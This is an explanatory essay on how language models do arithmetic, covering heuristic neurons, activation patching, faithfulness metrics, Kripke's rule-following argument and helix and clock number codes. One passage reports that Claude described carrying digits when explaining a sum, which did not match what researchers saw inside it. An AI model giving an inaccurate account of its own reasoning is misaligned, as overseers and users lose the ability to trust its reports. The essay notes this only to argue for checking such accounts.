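# Procedural imitation and conceptual competence in how language models do arithmetic

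## What it takes to know how to add

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. It has no built-in calculator, but it can add and multiply, often correctly, and researchers disagree about how. It may run an algorithm, a fixed set of steps that gives the right answer to every problem of a given kind, however large the numbers. It may combine heuristics, narrow rules that each make some answers more likely without determining the answer. Or it may only be doing procedural imitation, producing answers or worked steps that resemble its training examples without any rule that covers new cases. Conceptual competence is a separate ability to understand the principles behind the steps and use that understanding, for instance to adapt a method or recognize that an answer must be wrong.

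Addition is a good place to study all this because everyone agrees on the right answers and on one standard way to reach them. Take 457 + 568. The column method, which most children learn at school, sets one number under the other, units under units and tens under tens, and works from right to left:

- Units: 7 + 8 = 15. Write 5, carry 1.
- Tens: 5 + 6 = 11, and the carried 1 makes 12. Write 2, carry 1.
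- Hundreds: 4 + 5 = 9, and the carried 1 makes 10. Write 0, carry 1.
- Thousands: only the carried 1. Write 1.

A carry is the 1 added to the next column on the left when a column adds up to ten or more. It works because of place value. If the units column adds up to 15, for example, that is one ten and five units, so the ten belongs with the other tens. When two numbers are added, the carry never exceeds 1, since even 9 + 9 plus a carry is only 19. Someone who knows the hundred sums of two single digits and handles carries properly can therefore add numbers of any length.

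### Three ways to reach 1025

Now imagine three solvers that all return 1025.

One system adds by looking up stored answers. It can answer 457 + 568 because it has seen that sum before. A computer can easily store the sums of all 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers. But there are about 81 billion billion pairs of ten-digit numbers, so a table could cover only a tiny fraction of them.

Another way to add combines partial rules. A last-digit rule gives 5, because 7 + 8 ends in 5. A learned rough-size rule places the sum of a number near 455 and a number near 570 between 1021 and 1029. The only number in that range that ends in 5 is 1025. Neither rule involves a carry, and neither could produce the answer alone. If the size rule gave a wider range, such as 1020 to 1040, both 1025 and 1035 would fit, and the solver would need another rule to choose between them.

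The last solver runs the column method.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) considers whether the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using stored tables or the school method. It reports that one internal path instead estimates the sum while another works out its last digit. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found similar partial rules for 226 − 68 in Meta's Llama3-8B. One unit of the network responds when the result lies between 150 and 180, and another when it ends in 8. Both rules fit 158, 168 and 178, so other rules must help select 158.

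The solvers differ only on sums they haven't seen before. The table shows this for a partial-rules solver whose size rules apply only when each number being added is 1,000 or less.

| Sum | Stored answers | Partial rules | Column method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 457 + 568 (met before) | 1025 | 1025 | 1025 |
| 613 + 274 (never met) | no answer | 887 | 887 |
| 45,457 + 38,568 (never met, longer) | no answer | ends in 5, size unknown | 84,025 |

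A test made only of new three-digit sums would expose the table and miss the difference between the other two.

### How a language model meets the sum

Software cuts text into tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes, and the way it cuts numbers varies between models. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-rithmetic* that GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left and puts any one or two left over into a final token. They found strong evidence that Claude Opus 4.1 does much the same and that Gemini 2.5 gives each digit its own token. For GPT-5, 457 is a single token, while 1025 is "102" followed by "5", so the token boundaries do not line up with the columns for ones, tens and hundreds. Nothing in the token for 457 marks the 4 as hundreds, so the model has to learn that from its training text.

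The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from what earlier layers have left there and adds the result. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, compare this to a jury with a new panel every morning, where each panel has only its predecessors' notes. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. One run through the layers, called a forward pass, yields one token, which the model adds to the text before running again. Because the number of layers is fixed, the model can perform only a limited number of successive steps before producing each token.

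Bie and colleagues point out that the column method works from right to left, whereas a model writes its answer from left to right. A model that writes its answer straight away therefore has to account for the units column before it writes the first digit. For example, 457 + 542 = 999, but 458 + 542 = 1000. Raising the last digit of the first number by one changes every digit of the answer and makes it longer, because the carry travels through all the columns (a carry chain).

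A model can get round this by first writing out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. Each step becomes input to later forward passes, so the model can add one column at a time, noting any carry, and only has to work out a small sum at each step. But the written steps may not be what produces the answer. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had got 95 from 36 + 59, it described adding the units and carrying the 1, which did not match what they had seen inside it. Claude gave that explanation after the answer, so it was not strictly a chain of thought, but it is a reason not to trust a model's account of its own arithmetic without checking it.

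### Running a procedure and grasping it

So far we have discussed which procedure a model runs. People often confuse this with whether the model understands why the procedure works, but answering one question doesn't settle the other.

A pocket calculator has an algorithm for addition but no concepts. It can add any two numbers that fit its display, yet nothing in it represents the fact that a carried 1 is worth ten of the units in the column it came from. Conversely, a child may be able to explain with blocks why ten units make a ten, but lose track of both carries and write 915 for 457 + 568. Education researchers call the ability to carry out the algorithm procedural knowledge, and the understanding of why it works conceptual knowledge. *Fostering Formal Commutativity Knowledge with Approximate Arithmetic* adopts the terms "knowing how" and "knowing why" for them.

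The separation between arithmetical procedure and concept is well documented in people. Dowker (2023), in *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition*, reviews patients whose brain disorders damaged their command of arithmetical facts and procedures but spared their conceptual knowledge, and others who kept the facts but lost the concepts. One patient, Mr N, could not reliably add 2 and 2, yet he could place numbers roughly on a line and reject wildly wrong answers to sums. His case shows only part of the split, because a feel for size is not the same as understanding place value. The separation also occurs without injury. Dowker describes a university student with a top grade in school mathematics who scored zero on a test of subtraction with borrowing. In a study of 291 primary school children, she also found marked gaps, in every direction, between calculating, estimating and working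 out new sums from known ones.

In those same children, the abilities did tend to go together, so a teacher who hears a good explanation of carrying can reasonably expect decent sums as well. Queloz and Beckmann argue that inferring other abilities from one display of competence works well enough for people but is risky for language models, where quite separate mechanisms may produce the explanation and the sum. If they are right, a model's answer to a sum, right or wrong, is weak evidence of whether it has the concept, so the concept needs to be tested separately.

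### Why right answers do not identify the procedure

Testing a model on many sums may not settle even whether it follows the procedure for addition. It could get ten thousand sums right without adding.

The philosopher Saul Kripke showed what is wrong with this in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the argument. Suppose you have never dealt with numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic replies that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus":

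$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Kripke imagines that you have never added a number as large as 57. His sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a rule that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, the right answer to 68 + 57 is 5. Kripke agrees that the suggestion is absurd, but every sum you have ever done fits it. Whatever sums you have done, the sceptic can choose a rule that departs from addition anywhere above the largest number you have added, and can give any answers from there on, so any finite record of sums fits endlessly many rules.

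The obvious replies to the sceptic face problems. Having learned a general instruction, such as "add the columns and carry", doesn't settle which function you meant, because the words of the instruction have also had only finitely many uses and the sceptic can reinterpret them too. Your disposition to give the sum and not 5 doesn't settle it either, because some numbers are too large for you to have any disposition to add them, and the sceptic can claim that your function differs from addition only there. Kripke also considers the idea that you embody an adding machine, but a real machine is finite and can break down, so its behaviour alone does not determine which function it is meant to compute.

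Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply the argument to language models. The training data are the finite record, and a test on unfamiliar sums extends that record but leaves it finite. They also gave models an explicit rule for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to write out the state of the calculation at every step, then the sum. On 100 five-digit problems, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B got 90 sums right, but its written steps were also correct in only 24 of those 90. The other 66 right answers did not come from a correct written run of the rule, and the experiment does not show how the model reached them.

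Kripke's argument in its full form is too strong to be useful here, because it applies to people as well as to machines. Inspecting the inside of a network would not answer it either, since his sceptic grants you complete knowledge of your own mind and behaviour and still doubts which rule you are following. A researcher only has to distinguish between the few rules that a trained network might plausibly have learned, such as a table, a set of partial rules or the column method, and can ignore the other rules that someone could invent.

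Rules rather like quus do occur in practice, though. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a small network, studied by Quirke and Barez, that adds five-digit numbers but fails on rare cases such as 77778 + 22222 = 100000, where a carry must pass through four columns in a row. If the digits are random, such a carry occurs about once in 22,000 sums. A test of a thousand random sums would most likely contain no such case, so the network could pass it without having the general rule.

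That example also suggests testing new cases where the plausible rules give different answers. Long carry chains or much longer numbers may provide such cases. Errors are also informative when there are many of them. A single wrong answer, such as 1015 for 457 + 568, might come from a dropped carry or from a size rule that gave the wrong ten. Over many errors the two should look different, because dropped carries occur only where a carry was due. Bie and colleagues sorted models' mistakes in roughly this way and found that most were either wrong carries in borderline columns or misaligned numbers.

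The most direct evidence comes from inside the network. Researchers can look for a circuit, the parts that together produce a given behaviour, and test it by activation patching. They replace some of the internal activity on one sum with activity from another and check whether the output changes as predicted. This reveals more about the procedure than any list of answers, but the evidence is incomplete. Anthropic acknowledges that its own tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

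Researchers have drawn different conclusions from such evidence. Nikankin and colleagues hold that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many narrow patterns that together usually produce the right answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that the three models they studied run an algorithm that represents numbers on a helix (the shape of a coiled spring) and looks nothing like the school method. Others think that models know the column method but make slips in carrying it out. Bie and colleagues report error patterns in *AI-rithmetic* that fit this view, although they conclude that models have not found a reliable way to add. One view in mathematics education, drawn from the study of children, is that skill with a procedure and understanding of its principles are different kinds of knowledge that need different tests.

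## The view that models combine many learned patterns

Nikankin and colleagues make the most detailed case that language models do arithmetic with many narrow rules. They located the parts of a network that its arithmetic depends on, labelled individual units in those parts by what each responds to, and switched units off to see which problems the model got wrong. They worked mainly on Llama3-8B and repeated the work on the larger Llama3-70B and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

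Each problem had four tokens: a number, one of the four operators, a second number and an equals sign, as in 226 − 68 =. The numbers ran from 0 to 300, and the answer also had to be a single token, which in the Llama models allows results up to about 1,000. The model answered in one forward pass, with no worked steps. To find the circuit, Nikankin and colleagues used 100 problems per operator, all of which the model answered correctly.

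### Finding the circuit

Each layer of these networks contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between tokens, for instance from the 68 to the equals sign. The MLP processes each token's position separately and contains thousands of units called neurons.

Activation patching shows which components matter. The researchers ran the model on one problem, say 21 + 17 =, and saved its internal activity. Then they ran it on 226 − 68 =, overwrote the output of one component with the saved output, and recorded how far the prediction moved. They did this for every component at every token position and averaged this score over many problems:

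$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right) - 1$$

Here r is the right answer (158), r′ is the answer to the other problem (38), and P and P* are the model's probabilities before and after the patch. Suppose a patch lowers the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03. The first ratio is then 3, the second is 2, and the component scores 1.5. A component that plays no part in the calculation scores about 0.

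A high score means that the component handles something that differs between the two problems. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the method doesn't detect components that treat both problems alike, and that its results hold only for the kind of input tested.

Very few attention heads matter for arithmetic. In Llama3-8B, the same three heads are used for all four operators, and each copies either the first number, the operator or the second number to the last position, the equals sign. From about the middle of the network onwards, the MLPs at that position do most of the remaining computation.

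To check that this list was complete enough, the researchers measured the circuit's faithfulness. They left the circuit alone and replaced the output of every other component with its average over many arithmetic problems, which carries no information about the particular sum. The score is the share of the model's behaviour that survives:

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\varnothing)}{NL(M) - NL(\varnothing)}$$

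A logit is the raw score a model gives each possible next token. NL is the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit of any token. M is the whole model, whose NL is 1 on any problem it gets right, and ∅ is the network with everything averaged out. The circuit scored 0.96 on average across the operators, and its lowest score was 0.90, on multiplication.

A circuit can score high on faithfulness and still give wrong answers, so 0.96 does not mean that 96% of sums are correct. If the right answer's logit is 19 and a wrong answer's is 20, NL is 0.95. With NL(∅) at, say, 0.4, faithfulness would be about 0.92, even though the circuit would give the wrong answer. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that such scores are highly sensitive to small changes in how researchers disable the other components.

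A high faithfulness score also doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed additions with an unrelated task, recalling which object a text had placed in which box, and searched for one circuit to cover both. That circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic, the same as a circuit found from arithmetic alone, even though the arithmetic circuit failed on the box task (−0.17). Researchers can therefore use faithfulness to find which parts of a model to study, but they still have to work out what those parts do.

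To narrow the search further, Nikankin and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers. They trained one for each layer and token position to read the answer, out of 1,000 possibilities, from the network's activity. The probes succeeded reliably only at the last position from layer 16 of 32 onward, so the researchers concluded that the MLPs in those layers write the answer. It is unclear what a successful probe shows, because it may pick up features that the network never uses. Belinkov, a coauthor of the study, had already discussed this problem in *Probing Classifiers* (2021). It matters little here because later experiments tested the neurons directly.

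### Sorting the neurons

An MLP's output is a sum with one term for each neuron:

$$h_{out} = \sum_n h_n v_n$$

The activation $h_n$ is how strongly neuron n fires on the current input. The vector $v_n$ is fixed, and for some neurons it raises the logits of particular answers. A neuron can therefore work as a small rule that makes certain answers more likely when the input has a certain pattern.

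Most neurons made almost no difference when the researchers patched them one at a time. The researchers could keep only the 200 most important neurons in each later layer, about 1.5% of the total, replace the others in those layers with their average activity, and still get high faithfulness. They then plotted each important neuron's activity over all pairs of numbers from 0 to 300. Many plots showed regular patterns, which they grouped into five types.

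| Type | The neuron fires when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | a number or the result lies in an interval | result between 150 and 180 |
| Modulo | a number or the result leaves a certain remainder | result divisible by 13 |
| Pattern | the digits match a template | tens digit of the result is 6 |
| Identical numbers | both numbers are the same | in subtraction, favours 0 |
| Multi-result | the result is one of a few unrelated values (division only) | 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

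A program sorted the neurons. For a rule that covers k problems, it picked the k problems on which a neuron was most active. For rules about the result, it also took into account how strongly the neuron promoted the right answer. The neuron got the rule's label if the rule covered at least 60% of the k problems picked. For each operator, 91% of the top 3,200 neurons (200 in each of 16 layers) got at least one label.

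Neurons can qualify for some labels much more easily than others. "The result is even" is true of about half of all additions, so a neuron with no pattern would score about 50%, not far below the 60% threshold. The same neuron would score about 8% for "the result is divisible by 13". The 91% figure is therefore more convincing for narrow rules than for broad ones. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people defined the types, and they chose the threshold by estimating false matches by hand.

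### How 226 − 68 becomes 158

The range rule and the last-digit rule leave 158, 168 and 178 as candidates, and several other rules in the catalogue could distinguish between them. One such rule uses the remainder after division by 3, which is 2 for 158, 0 for 168 and 1 for 178. The table assumes that each matching rule adds one point to an answer's logit. The point values and the choice of the third rule are invented.

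| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Leaves 2 on division by 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 178 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 152 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 458 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

No rule excludes any answer. 158 comes out on top because it's the only number that all three favour.

Some neurons respond to the numbers in a problem without promoting any particular answer. One that fires on this problem responds only to the second number, when dividing that number by 50 leaves a remainder between 5 and 25 (68 leaves 18). Nikankin and colleagues call such neurons indirect heuristics and think they supply features to later layers.

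In the school method, borrowing determines whether the answer is 158 or 168. Someone who forgets to take the borrowed ten from the tens column gets 168. In a bag of heuristics, no neuron has to represent the borrow, but some neurons must be sensitive enough to both numbers in the problem to tell the two results apart.

### Switching the neurons off

A label describes when a neuron fires, but doesn't show that the neuron affects the model's answers to the sums it fires on. So for each rule, the researchers took 100 correctly answered problems that the rule covers and 100 that it doesn't, set the rule's neurons to zero, and ran the model again.

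| Operator | Accuracy on problems the rule covers | Accuracy on other problems |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 56% | 86% |
| Subtraction | 64% | 88% |
| Multiplication | 80% | 89% |
| Division | 78% | 91% |

Nikankin and colleagues report that accuracy on covered problems fell by an average of 29%, from a starting accuracy of 95%. The contrast is clear for addition and subtraction but fairly small for multiplication.

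The researchers give two reasons why accuracy didn't collapse. Some neurons fail to fire on problems that their rule covers, and each problem draws on several rules, so the other rules still favour the right answer. In a second experiment, for each problem, they switched off neurons from all the rules that applied to it. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply. This is probably the best evidence for the view, because the neurons' rule labels predicted which ones the model would need for a given problem.

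Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, traced the important neurons for six tasks, including two-digit addition, in five models. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of those important for a typical example. This looks like further support for the view that models combine many learned patterns, since each sum would then draw on its own selection of them. But recurrence was low across the tasks in general, so the result may reflect how models use neurons more than how they do arithmetic.

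Nikankin and colleagues also tested whether the bag of heuristics emerged late in training and covered up an earlier method. They examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000, the earliest they considered good at arithmetic, to the last at step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. At each checkpoint, those already in place accounted on average for 79% of the heuristics' contribution, and switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. On their project page, they conclude that a separate algorithmic mechanism is unlikely.

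Pythia is a poor model for this purpose, though. Even when fully trained, it got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right. It got 75% of divisions right, but that overstates its ability because half of those problems have the answer 0. The researchers traced how a model that mostly can't add learned to get some problems right, and Llama3-8B, which got 97% of additions right, may have learned differently.

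### Neither a table nor an algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues argue that the model combines memorized rules, which is something between memorizing whole arithmetic problems and following an algorithm. They reject memorization of whole problems because the neurons are too general. Among subtractions with numbers up to 300, more than 4,000 have a result between 150 and 180, and one neuron is used for all of them. They reject the idea that the model follows an algorithm because the rules are unrelated to each other, their contributions add up in no particular order, and the model makes mistakes that a sound procedure wouldn't.

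They also tried to explain the mistakes by comparing 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The failed problems had more relevant neurons, on average, than the successful ones, so a shortage of rules doesn't seem to be the cause. But those neurons together gave the right answer slightly less support. This suggests that the model errs when rules fire weakly, or not at all, where they should. If the remainder rule in the example failed to fire on 226 − 68, then 158, 168 and 178 would tie, and the model could answer 10 or 20 too high. However, both the difference in support and the sample were small.

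The contrast with an algorithm is less sharp for numbers this small. The catalogue includes rules for the remainders on division by 7, 11 and 13. If these rules were perfect, together they would uniquely identify every whole number from 0 to 1,000, because 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001. A model that combined them would make no mistakes on the study's problems. It would fail only on larger numbers, where 158 and 1,159, for example, leave the same three remainders. The model's mistakes therefore show that its rules are imperfect, but larger numbers would be needed to show that even perfect rules of this kind are inadequate.

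### What the evidence leaves open

The study covers small numbers, single-token answers and one forward pass. A model that writes out its steps could use the same neurons for each small sum and still follow the column method overall, but the experiments do not test this.

Even within a forward pass, the sorting could find only heuristics because the catalogue contained nothing else. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), a study of how models compare measurements, avoids this problem by testing the correct rule alongside the heuristics. It derives both from the task and tests which best predicts the model's behaviour. The heuristics predicted it better. However, a good fit alone does not establish which algorithm a model uses. In experiments on small networks, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several different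 algorithms could match the same network's internal activity perfectly.

A neuron that fires for results between 150 and 180 must receive some information about the difference between the two numbers, so part of the subtraction must already have happened before it fires. The labelled neurons could be the last stage of a more orderly calculation, such as the one on helical number codes that Kantamneni and Tegmark propose. Testing neurons one at a time may not settle this, because *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one part at a time can miss interactions between parts.

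In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) identified groups of neurons in Llama3-8B tied to the units, tens and hundreds digits, a more orderly arrangement than a "bag" of heuristics. When they ran the model on 347 + 231 and replaced the activity of the units group with its activity from 261 + 512, the answer changed from 578 to 573, taking its units digit from the second sum, 773. Across 200 such pairs, the swap produced the intended answer 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the heuristics may be fragments of digit-by-digit circuits, because a neuron for even results belonged to the units group and one for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. They based this suggestion on only a small selection of neurons, and the digit swaps involved no carries.

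How a model splits numbers into tokens also matters. Nikankin and colleagues note that a model with one token per digit might give a different result, since the methods people use depend on separating the digits. Baeumel and colleagues studied such a model, Gemma 2 9B. For 347 + 231, its first forward pass only has to produce the 5 of 578. They found a large group of neurons for the hundreds digit, a smaller one for the tens that fades in later layers, and none for the units, which fits other evidence that such models compute just one digit ahead. A neuron that promotes whole results between 150 and 180 would be no use in Gemma, because no single token stands for 158, though rules about single digits could still work.

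### The same sum in symbols, words and code

Nikankin and colleagues used only problems written in symbols, so the neurons they identified might have been tied to how an equation looks. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested this in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026) by giving three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. The form affected accuracy. Llama-3-8B got 75% of multiplications right in symbols, 97% in code and 65% in word problems.

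When the important neurons were identified separately for each form, the lists overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and less further down the rankings, so the forms seem to share a small set of important neurons. Keeping only the shared neurons in the later MLPs preserved most of the performance on addition and subtraction, and removing them destroyed it. Removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

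Naganna and colleagues next looked at calculations that the model got right in one form and wrong in another. They copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one, at the last token only. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85% in multiplication. For division, it corrected about 90% when the successful run was a word problem, but the results were less consistent when it was code. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures mostly come from different activity in one shared circuit rather than from a separate circuit for each form.

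The sharing is good evidence that the neurons do more than respond to familiar notation. The repairs are harder to interpret. These neurons write the answer, and the copied activity came from a run that got the same calculation right, so the patch may simply have supplied a finished answer. If so, the repairs show that the failed run went wrong at or before these neurons, but not how.

The labels carried over less well than the neurons. On average, 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B got exactly the same types in all three forms. Addition had the highest share, 53.9%, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Partial agreement was much higher, but a neuron that looks like a range rule in an equation may look different in a word problem.

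## The view that models run an algorithm unlike the school one

Several research groups think that the narrow rules in a network rest on an earlier, general computation that treats every pair of numbers the same way. The network codes each number as positions on a few circles and adds by combining angles, much as people count hours on a clock face. It doesn't add column by column, as the school method does.

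### Adding on a clock

The idea comes from very small networks trained only on modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8 + 6 = 2, because 14 divided by 12 leaves 2. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that such networks convert addition into rotation about a circle. The networks first memorized their training examples, somewhat like a lookup table, then gradually built up the rotation method, which is more like a rule, and finally lost the memorized answers.

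Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, set out this "clock" algorithm in three steps:

1. Place each number on a circle. If there are p numbers, a sits at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w is 2π/p or a whole multiple of it.
2. Add the two angles, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and the matching identity for the sine.
3. Score every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right.

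On the 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. These angles add up to 420°, a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is the position of 2.

The second step requires the network to multiply. Zhong and colleagues trained a network whose attention was fixed, which made multiplication hard, and it learned a different method, which they called the "pizza" algorithm. This method averages the two points. All pairs with the same sum have averages on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the average is on. The score for each answer becomes

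$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor is a weakness because when the two numbers sit opposite each other, like 1 and 7 on the 12-hour clock, their average is the centre of the circle and every answer scores zero. The network avoided this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair that is opposite on one circle is not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left it with only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

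McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock, the pizza and the solutions found by simpler networks are versions of one method. They relate it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which allows a large modular sum to be split into several small ones. The theorem implies, for example, that the remainders on division by 7, 11 and 13 are enough to identify any whole number up to 1,000. The networks split the sum only approximately. Each neuron's activation follows a wave, so the neuron responds to a group of numbers close together on its circle rather than to one exact remainder.

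The waves then add up. With n possible answers and m circles, McCracken and colleagues give an answer that is d too high a score of

$$\cos\frac{2\pi f_1 d}{n} + \cos\frac{2\pi f_2 d}{n} + \dots + \cos\frac{2\pi f_m d}{n}$$

where each frequency f is how many times that circle's wave repeats over the n numbers. At the right answer, d is 0 and every term equals 1. With n = 59, a wave of frequency 1 gives the next number along 0.99, which is almost no separation, but a wave of frequency 17 gives it −0.24. The researchers proved that the number of frequencies needed for a clear winner grows only with the logarithm of n. They then replaced the neurons of trained networks with fitted waves and found that accuracy survived across a wide range of architectures and training settings.

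### A line and four circles

Those networks learned only modular addition, so they could have been a special case. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the clock in three general language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested each model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, each with a single-token answer. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

They first ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and looked for regularities in its activity after the first layer. Some of the activity repeated every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. They added a period of 100, partly because the signal there was strong and partly because our number system is base 10. Up to 99, the activity also contained a component that rose roughly in a straight line. They therefore modelled the activity at the token for a number a as

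$$h_a = C\,B(a)^T$$

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right]$$

B(a) has nine entries, one for the line and two for each of the four circles. C is a matrix, fitted separately at each layer, that maps those nine entries to the thousands of values in the network's activity. With only one circle, the formula would describe an ordinary helix, because as a increases, the point moves along the line while going round the circle. The version with four circles is a generalized helix.

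Here is 36 + 59 in this code:

| Circle | 36 | 59 | Sum on the circle | What the answer can be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | any odd number |
| Period 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 (5 is a full turn) | any number ending in 0 or 5 |
| Period 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 (15 is a turn and a half) | any number ending in 5 |
| Period 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | 95, 195, 295 and so on |

All four circles repeat every 100 numbers, so 95 and 195 have the same position on each of them. Only the line separates the two, and even a fairly inaccurate line is enough because the candidates are 100 apart.

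The line alone would be a poor way to add. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number code and tried adding with only that. The fit was excellent (R² = 0.997), but for sums below 100 the line got less than 20% right, against more than 80% for GPT-J itself. A tiny error along the line is enough to turn 95 into 94, whereas a small error on the period-2 circle would not confuse them because they are on opposite sides.

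### Testing the helix

To check that GPT-J uses this code, Kantamneni and Tegmark applied activation patching to the first number. They ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number, replaced the activity at that token with what the formula gives for the original number, and measured how far the logit of the original answer rose. They compared the helix with other descriptions of the same activity:

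| What they patched in | Rise in the right answer's logit |
|---|---|
| The full original activity | 8.34 |
| Helix (line and four circles) | 7.21 |
| Four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 6.13 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 |

PCA summarizes activity by the directions in which it varies most, without any theory of what they mean. With nine dimensions each, the helix did better than PCA and recovered about 86% of the full effect. It also did better on numbers left out of the fitting. When the researchers shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, the helix had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

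The helix did worse than PCA on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, so the model's representation of numbers must contain something else that those tasks use. For addition, removing the helix directions hurt performance about as much as removing all of the layer's activity at that token.

### From two helices to an answer

In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark divide the calculation into four stages:

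1. The model codes a and b as helices, each on its own token.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18, with help from a few heads, produce the helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, again with a few heads, turn that helix into logits for the possible answers.

The evidence for this division comes from both attention heads and neurons. Of GPT-J's 448 attention heads, 20 account for 84% of the heads' combined effect, and most of these either carry the two input helices or output the sum's helix. Among the important neurons, those before layer 19 depend mainly on a and b separately, while later ones depend mainly on a + b. The researchers replaced the inputs to these neurons with fitted waves of period 2, 5, 10 and 100, and kept about 75% of the performance they got with the real inputs.

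Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the model combines the helices in stage 3, where the addition happens, though they know the inputs, the outputs and which layers perform it. They suspect that the MLPs use trigonometric identities like the one in the clock algorithm. Calling the method a clock therefore rests on the codes before and after the addition, and a different operation could link the same two codes, as the pizza algorithm shows. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other two models, so they think it likely that Llama uses a modified method.

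GPT-J's mistakes fit the circles better than they fit the school method. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. A dropped carry could make an answer 10 too low only when the units add up to ten or more, but these errors were not significantly more common on such sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark trace the errors to the last stage, where the logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so if the answer is 95, then 85 and 105 also get high logits. The logits also tend to be higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why answers are more often 10 too low than 10 too high.

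### August plus six

Much of the missing detail for Llama comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a study by the interpretability company Goodfire and several universities. The study tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as which month comes six months after August. Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February, all in one forward pass. Models are known to represent the months on a circle of their own, but Llama does not find the answer by moving six steps round it.

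The addition happens in the MLP at layer 18, at the last token. Just before this MLP, the researchers could change the month or the number of months separately by swapping activity between prompts. Just after it, they could swap the answer but could no longer cleanly change either input on its own. A circle of months did not reliably appear at the last token until layers 22 to 25. The same pattern held for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

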